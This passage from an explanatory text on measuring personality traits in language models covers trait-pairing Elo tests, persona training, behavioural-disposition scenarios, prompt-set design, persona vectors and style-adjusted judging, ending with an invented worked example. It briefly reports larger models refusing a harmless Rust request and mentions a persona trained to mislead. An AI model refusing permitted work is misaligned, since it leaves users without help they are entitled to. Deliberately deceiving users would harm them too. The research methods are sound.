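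Ability matters less here because few of the requests have a right answer. In one case, larger models refused a harmless request for code using the "unsafe" keyword in the programming language Rust, while smaller ones wrote it. The study does not control for the template, which is usually true of studies of commercial models. In a post about the study, Zhang and colleagues say that the list of values favours those Claude expresses most, that they mainly used Claude models as judges, and that the differences could come from pre-training as well as the guidelines.

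The team also counted the values only on requests where the models disagreed strongly. This finds differences efficiently, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

### Prompts that offer a model two traits

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained the characters themselves, so they knew what their test should find. They trained each of three small instruct models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) towards 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and nonchalant. About ten first-person statements defined each persona. A larger model gave answers in that persona, and they trained the small model to prefer those answers to its own. They then trained the small model on texts in which it described itself or talked to a copy of itself.

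To measure the result, the team wrote a system prompt that named two of about 150 traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model answered a WildChat prompt, and an LLM judge decided which trait it had chosen. From 25,000 such choices, the team calculated an Elo score for each trait, using the rating system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, a trait with score R₁ beats a trait with score R₂ with probability

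1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

The method detected the team's persona training. After all three models had trained on the loving persona, the average rank correlation between their trait scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87. But the system prompt names the traits, so a high score doesn't show that a model would display the trait without being told to. The judge also has to pick one of the two traits even if the answer shows neither. So a model that writes numbered lists by habit will tend to score well on "structured", and a model that can't write a passable metaphor will score badly on "poetic" even if it strongly favours that trait.

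Maiya and colleagues used three wordings of the instruction. Two asked the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt or the one that felt most like itself, and the third asked it to choose at random. The random wording is a useful control because a model that followed it perfectly would show no preferences, so any preferences that remain come from habit or from the judge.

The team also tried to make the models drop their personas by adding instructions such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." to 500 prompts. A classifier then guessed which of the 11 personas had produced each answer. On average, it recognised the trained personas better than those created by a system prompt or by steering. In another test, the original model gave the first answer, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the trained model replied. The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to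 1, was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen.

These tests show that the trained manner persists, which is part of what makes a tendency a trait. We can't tell from them which part of the manner persists, because the classifier was given the answers with their layout. The original Llama gave six numbered points with bold labels when asked whether it is normal to call the police about a neighbour's barking dog, while its nonchalant version wrote one relaxed paragraph. The classifier could not tell 11 trained personas apart from the missing list alone, but a layout peculiar to one persona would help identify it.

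When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama and the trained versions quoted in the paper all refuse, but one is curt, one gently suggests healthier approaches and one jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger. The difference in manner therefore can't come from one version refusing and another complying.

Maiya and colleagues report notable changes in ability only for a persona trained to mislead. But in their results, Qwen's loving version scored 7 points lower than the original on TruthfulQA and more than 10 points higher on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning.

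### The same test on released models

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) ran almost the same test on nine models from nine developers, with 144 traits and 10,256 choices per model. The models were much alike. The rank correlation between two models' trait scores averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.636 to 0.906. Six of the nine ranked "structured" first, and all nine put "foolish" and "sycophantic" among their bottom 15.

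The models' rankings differed most for traits in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful". The standard deviation of a trait's rank across models was about 9 at the top of the list, 16 at the bottom and 22.5 in the middle. Krishna and colleagues argue that these middle traits form a model's distinct personality.

Part of that pattern is arithmetic. A trait can average a rank near 1 only if almost every model ranks it there, but a trait with a middling average may be ranked high by some models and low by others. Chance also affects the middle ranks more. Each trait took part in only about 140 choices per model, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Where many scores lie close together, an error of that size can move a trait many places. Running the same model twice would show how far ranks move by chance. Still, the models agree more than they would by chance.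 If the nine rankings were unrelated, a trait's rank would have a standard deviation of about 42, and even "poetic" reached only 36.8.

The team also compared GPT-4o with GPT-5.1. "Patient" rose from 79th place to 17th, "enthusiastic" fell by 47 places, and "poetic" fell from 29th to 124th. This fits the complaints of users who found GPT-5 colder when it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. By rank correlation, GPT-5.1 was closer to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from a rival company (0.906), than to its own predecessor, GPT-4o (0.831).

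The most popular traits, however, are the hardest to separate from formatting. "Structured", "systematic" and "methodical" all describe an answer with headings and numbered steps, so the models may share a formatting style as much as a character. Krishna and colleagues also tested cheaper versions of several models, such as Claude Haiku instead of Claude Opus, and assumed that the results would hold for the larger ones. The differences they found between developers' models could therefore be partly due to model size.

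### Situations with two courses of action

A test can also avoid mentioning the trait. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into requests for advice. Gemini 3 wrote 16 situations for each of 155 statements, each with one course of action that fits the statement and one that contradicts it. In one situation, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. People unanimously preferred to wait, but Grok 4 advised booking.

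Three people checked every situation, and the team kept the 2,262 that all three accepted. The team also attached the wrong statements to 100 situations to test whether the checkers were paying attention. The rejection rate rose from 8 to 87 per cent, and most of the mismatched situations that the checkers accepted happened to fit their new statement.

Each of 25 models responded to every situation 20 times. Each answer could be no longer than two sentences and had to recommend exactly one action. An LLM judge only identified which action the answer recommended, and it agreed with the researchers on all 100 answers they checked by hand. A warm tone or a tidy table could hardly have affected the result, so this study controls for format and length best of the four.

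That control can hide differences in caution. Without the instruction to commit, most models said that both options were possible, and a model that hedges may be cautious by character. The forced choice also nearly eliminates refusals, since the judge identified a choice in 96 per cent of answers.

Taubenfeld and colleagues had ten people choose an action in each situation, which helps control for differences in ability. Where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters matched the majority much less often than large ones, probably because they misread the situation. The team therefore compared the models' recommendations with their self-reports only in situations where agreement was below 70 per cent and neither action was plainly right. Every model had rated itself below the midpoint for impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more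 than half the time.

In a shorter account of the work, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry (2026) report that frontier models lean in different directions where people are divided. These differences come from a minority of situations. When ten models each gave one answer, an average of at least 83 per cent of them recommended the same action, even where people were evenly split. If each model had chosen by coin toss, the average would have been about 62 per cent. Gemini models wrote the situations and judged the answers, so testing situations from another source would help to rule out quirks of Gemini's writing as an explanation.

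### Building a prompt set

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the warmth of two models. A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the feature that should bring out the trait:

- "My dog died on Tuesday. How do I cancel his insurance?"
- "My dog moved in with my sister on Tuesday. How do I cancel his insurance?"

A model that opens every answer with "Great question!" will do so in both cases, so its general friendliness cancels out when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The remaining difference measures how strongly the model responds to the user's loss.

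Any edit can change an answer a little, even one that leaves the meaning alone. The researcher therefore also needs a harmless rewording, such as "On Tuesday my dog died. What do I do to cancel his insurance?", and can calculate

specific effect = size of the change from adding the loss − size of the change from the rewording

*When Correct Decisions Hide Internal Stress* (2026) applies this kind of subtraction to the activations of models that read both images and text. Li and colleagues follow the same logic when they compare changing a role label with changing an ordinary word.

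The set should also include control prompts that don't call for the trait being measured, such as "What is 15 per cent of 80?". If the judge still rates one model as warmer on these, it is probably responding to emojis, length or general chattiness. Maczan's question about the combustion engine was a control of this kind for self-reference.

Researchers should write each prompt idea in several wordings and formats, such as a one-line text message, a formal email and a long, rambling story. If a difference between models appears in only one of these, it should be attributed to that format rather than to the models' character. Researchers should report the spread as well as the average, because an average can hide the fact that a model is warm in reply to stories and curt in reply to text messages.

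At least some prompts must be able to bring out the trait. Most of the WildChat prompts couldn't do this for the model that assumed its user was female. Prompts can also be so strong that they bring out the trait in every model. If both models console every user whose dog has died, the researcher needs milder cues to tell them apart, such as a user who mentions that the house is quiet now.

Finally, the researcher should hold back some prompts to test any difference found with the rest. If two identical models answer 50 prompts on each of 40 topics, chance alone will make one of them look warmer in about 65 per cent of the answers on its most favourable topic. A researcher who picks out that topic after seeing the results and reports the same 65 per cent is mistaking chance for a difference between the models. With new prompts on the topic, the figure should fall to about 50 per cent. Both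 halves of a minimal pair, and all rewordings of it, have to be kept together when the prompts are divided, or the held-out prompts will include near-copies of ones already used.

### Matching the context

Two models can receive the same prompt in different contexts. A comparison meant to support a claim about the models themselves should give both the same system prompt, or none. The chat template is an exception because each model usually needs its own to work properly. Comparing a model's behavior with and without its template is a separate experiment.

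Every model should be given the same scripted conversation history. If each model continues from its own earlier answers, one friendly opening can set the tone for the next ten turns, so a small difference can grow into a large one. Maiya and colleagues' "Tell me more" test avoids this by giving two versions of a trained model the same first answer. A disadvantage of scripts is that each model continues from words it might never have written.

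Researchers can limit the length of answers by cutting them off or by asking for short ones. Cutting every answer at 300 tokens applies the same limit to each model, but it removes the closing good wishes only from the wordier one. Asking for at most two sentences, as Taubenfeld and colleagues did, produces complete answers but also tests how well a model follows instructions.

Sampling settings should match too, and one answer per prompt is rarely enough. At a temperature of 0, a model that recommends an action 55 per cent of the time looks the same as one that recommends it 95 per cent of the time, because both give their most likely answer. Drawing 20 answers per prompt from each model at a temperature of 1 reveals the difference.

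### Persona vectors

Paired contexts can also produce an internal measure of a trait. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language to extract a direction for it from a model's activations. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of AI-written exam answers and AI grading, follows their recipe:

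1. Write system prompts that encourage the trait and others that encourage its opposite, with five versions of each.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. Keep only the answers that an LLM judge scores at 50 or more out of 100, both for showing the intended trait and for coherence.
4. At a chosen layer, subtract the average activation for the opposite from the average for the trait, as Maczan did to find his disclaimer direction. The result is the persona vector, v.

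To compare a model with its fine-tuned version, a researcher can measure how far the average activation has moved along this direction:

shift = (average activation after − average activation before) · v / ‖v‖

A shift can show that fine-tuning moved the model towards the state it enters when told to be warm, perhaps before its answers change noticeably. Researchers can also find the prompts where the shift is largest, and then add or subtract the vector to test whether the direction influences behaviour.

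However, the vector may contain more than the trait. A model told to be warm will probably also write longer answers with more exclamation marks, and the average will include those differences too. On one measure in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a contrast between personas scored almost the same as a contrast between styles (1.65 and 1.62), and the paper relies on a further test to separate them.

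Standard controls don't fully separate a trait from the style of the answers that express it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered models with random directions and with vectors built from answers with shuffled labels. Both had almost no effect, while the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much. This rules out that any vector of the same size would have the same effect. But shuffling the labels mixes up the style of the answers along with the trait, so a vector that captured only style could pass the same test.

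A better control is to build a second vector from long and short answers, or from answers with and without markdown, and remove its direction from the persona vector. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) uses this kind of subtraction to separate empathy into three directions, removing from each whatever it shares with the other two. The study also compares every persona with a neutral one, "You are a person", on the same 200 cases, so differences between the cases cancel out. If even empathy has several directions, a single score for warmth may hide opposite changes in its parts.

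If each model processes its own answers, the activations may differ only because the answers do. Running the same fixed text through both models isolates the effect of the change in the weights, but it measures how the models process warm text rather than how readily they generate it. Activations have no common coordinates across unrelated models, so a shift of 2 in Llama can't be compared with a shift of 3 in Qwen.

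### Adjusting for style

Two models in the same context will still write at different lengths and in different layouts, so a researcher may also adjust for style statistically. Let p be the probability that a judge picks Model B's answer as the warmer of two. A logistic model of that choice is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × length difference + β₂ × markdown difference

The length difference is B's length minus A's, divided by their sum. The markdown difference does the same with the number of headings, list items and bold phrases. The coefficients β₁ and β₂ capture how much the judge's choice follows style. When both differences are zero, only the intercept β₀ remains, so the gap at equal style is

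p at equal style = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀))

LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, introduced this approach as "style control" in 2024. Its version estimates a strength for every model on the site, whereas comparing two models requires only the intercept. Researchers who study character now use similar adjustments, as Contreras did with LLM judges' ratings.

The adjustment works only if the data contain some pairs of similar style. The answers from Kempf and colleagues' Qwen models rarely matched in length, so the intercept would be an extrapolation to answers that neither model writes. For fine-tuned models, it is sounder to use a comparison model trained on equally short but neutral answers.

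Another option is to have a third model rewrite both answers in a common format, such as plain paragraphs of 100 words, and let the judge compare those. Unlike regression, this doesn't assume that length affects the judge in a regular way, and it can remove habits that nobody thought to count. But it changes the answers, which regression leaves alone. The rewriter may cut a sentence of sympathy as padding, or add a polite phrase to a brusque answer, and so make two different models sound like itself. If the two methods disagree, the researcher should read the rewritten answers to see what is missing.

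Both methods can also remove too much. A model's terseness, or the time it takes to console someone, may be part of its character. Maiya and colleagues' nonchalant persona is an assistant that "keeps advice simple". The training was partly meant to produce answers like its short paragraph about the barking dog, so comparing it with the original at equal length would erase some of a trait that the researchers know is there. The regression could give the same result if a developer had shortened the answers to save money, because the lengths and the judge's choices could be identical.

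The best reply is to report both figures. The unadjusted gap includes everything the reader of an answer experiences, and the adjusted gap shows how much remains when style is equal. If the two gaps differ greatly, the claim depends on whether readers of the report count style as character. Asking both models for two-sentence answers gives further evidence, since a warm model should still include a kind word at that length.

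### A worked diff on warmth

In an invented example, a company wants to know whether its new assistant, Model B, is warmer than its old one, Model A. An LLM judge sees both answers to each of 1,000 everyday prompts, without names and in random order, and picks the warmer. Given two copies of Model A, it picks each about half the time. The results for A and B are as follows:

| Comparison | Judge picks B as warmer |
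|---|---|
| Each model in its own app | 72% |
| Same system prompt, history, length limit and sampling | 66% |
| Only the 900 prompts that both answered | 64% |
| At equal length and markdown | 57% |

The drop from 72 to 66 per cent comes from the context, mostly from the system prompt in B's app, which asks B to be friendly. On 100 prompts, at least one model refused. A refused far more often, usually in one flat sentence, and the judge preferred B on 84 of the 100. Without those prompts, B wins 576 of 900, or 64 per cent. The company reports the refusal rates separately, as 9 per cent for A and 2 per cent for B.

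B's answers are typically half as long again as A's, which makes the average length difference 0.2. They contain slightly less markdown, for an average difference of −0.1. The fitted coefficients are β₀ = 0.28, β₁ = 1.2 and β₂ = −0.5, so for a typical pair of answers

0.28 + 1.2 × 0.2 + (−0.5) × (−0.1) = 0.57

which corresponds to 64 per cent. The intercept alone, 0.28, corresponds to 57 per cent. The company reports both. Taking the steps in a different order would assign somewhat different amounts to context, refusals and style, because their effects overlap.

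The judge's 57 per cent preference for B on everyday prompts could still be due to B being chattier in general. The company therefore writes 400 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the user mentions a loss, an illness or a disappointment. With style held equal, the judge picks B for 66 per cent of the prompts with bad news and 56 per cent of those without, a difference of 10 percentage points.

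This could mean that A fails to notice when the user is upset. To test this, the company adds "I'm really upset about this" to each prompt with bad news. B's share only drops from 66 to 65 per cent, so a difference in reading ability explains little of its lead. B also often begins with "I'm so sorry to hear that", a stock phrase from its training dialogues. Removing the opening sentence from both models' answers to the original bad-news prompts lowers B's share from 66 to 62 per cent and leaves the other figure at 56, so the phrase accounts for some but not all of the extra advantage.

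The company then runs 1,000 pairs on topics and in wordings it has not used before, again without the opening sentences. B wins 61 per cent with bad news and 55 per cent without, a difference of 6 points with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 2 to 10.

The company can tell its customers that the judge found B's answers warmer than A's 72 per cent of the time in the apps as they are. It can make a narrower claim about the models themselves, that B responds somewhat more warmly than A to users with bad news, and that longer answers, refusals and a stock phrase don't fully explain the difference. To call B warmer in general, it would also need pairs in which the user has good news, because a model that consoles well may not be warm toward someone who has just passed a driving test.
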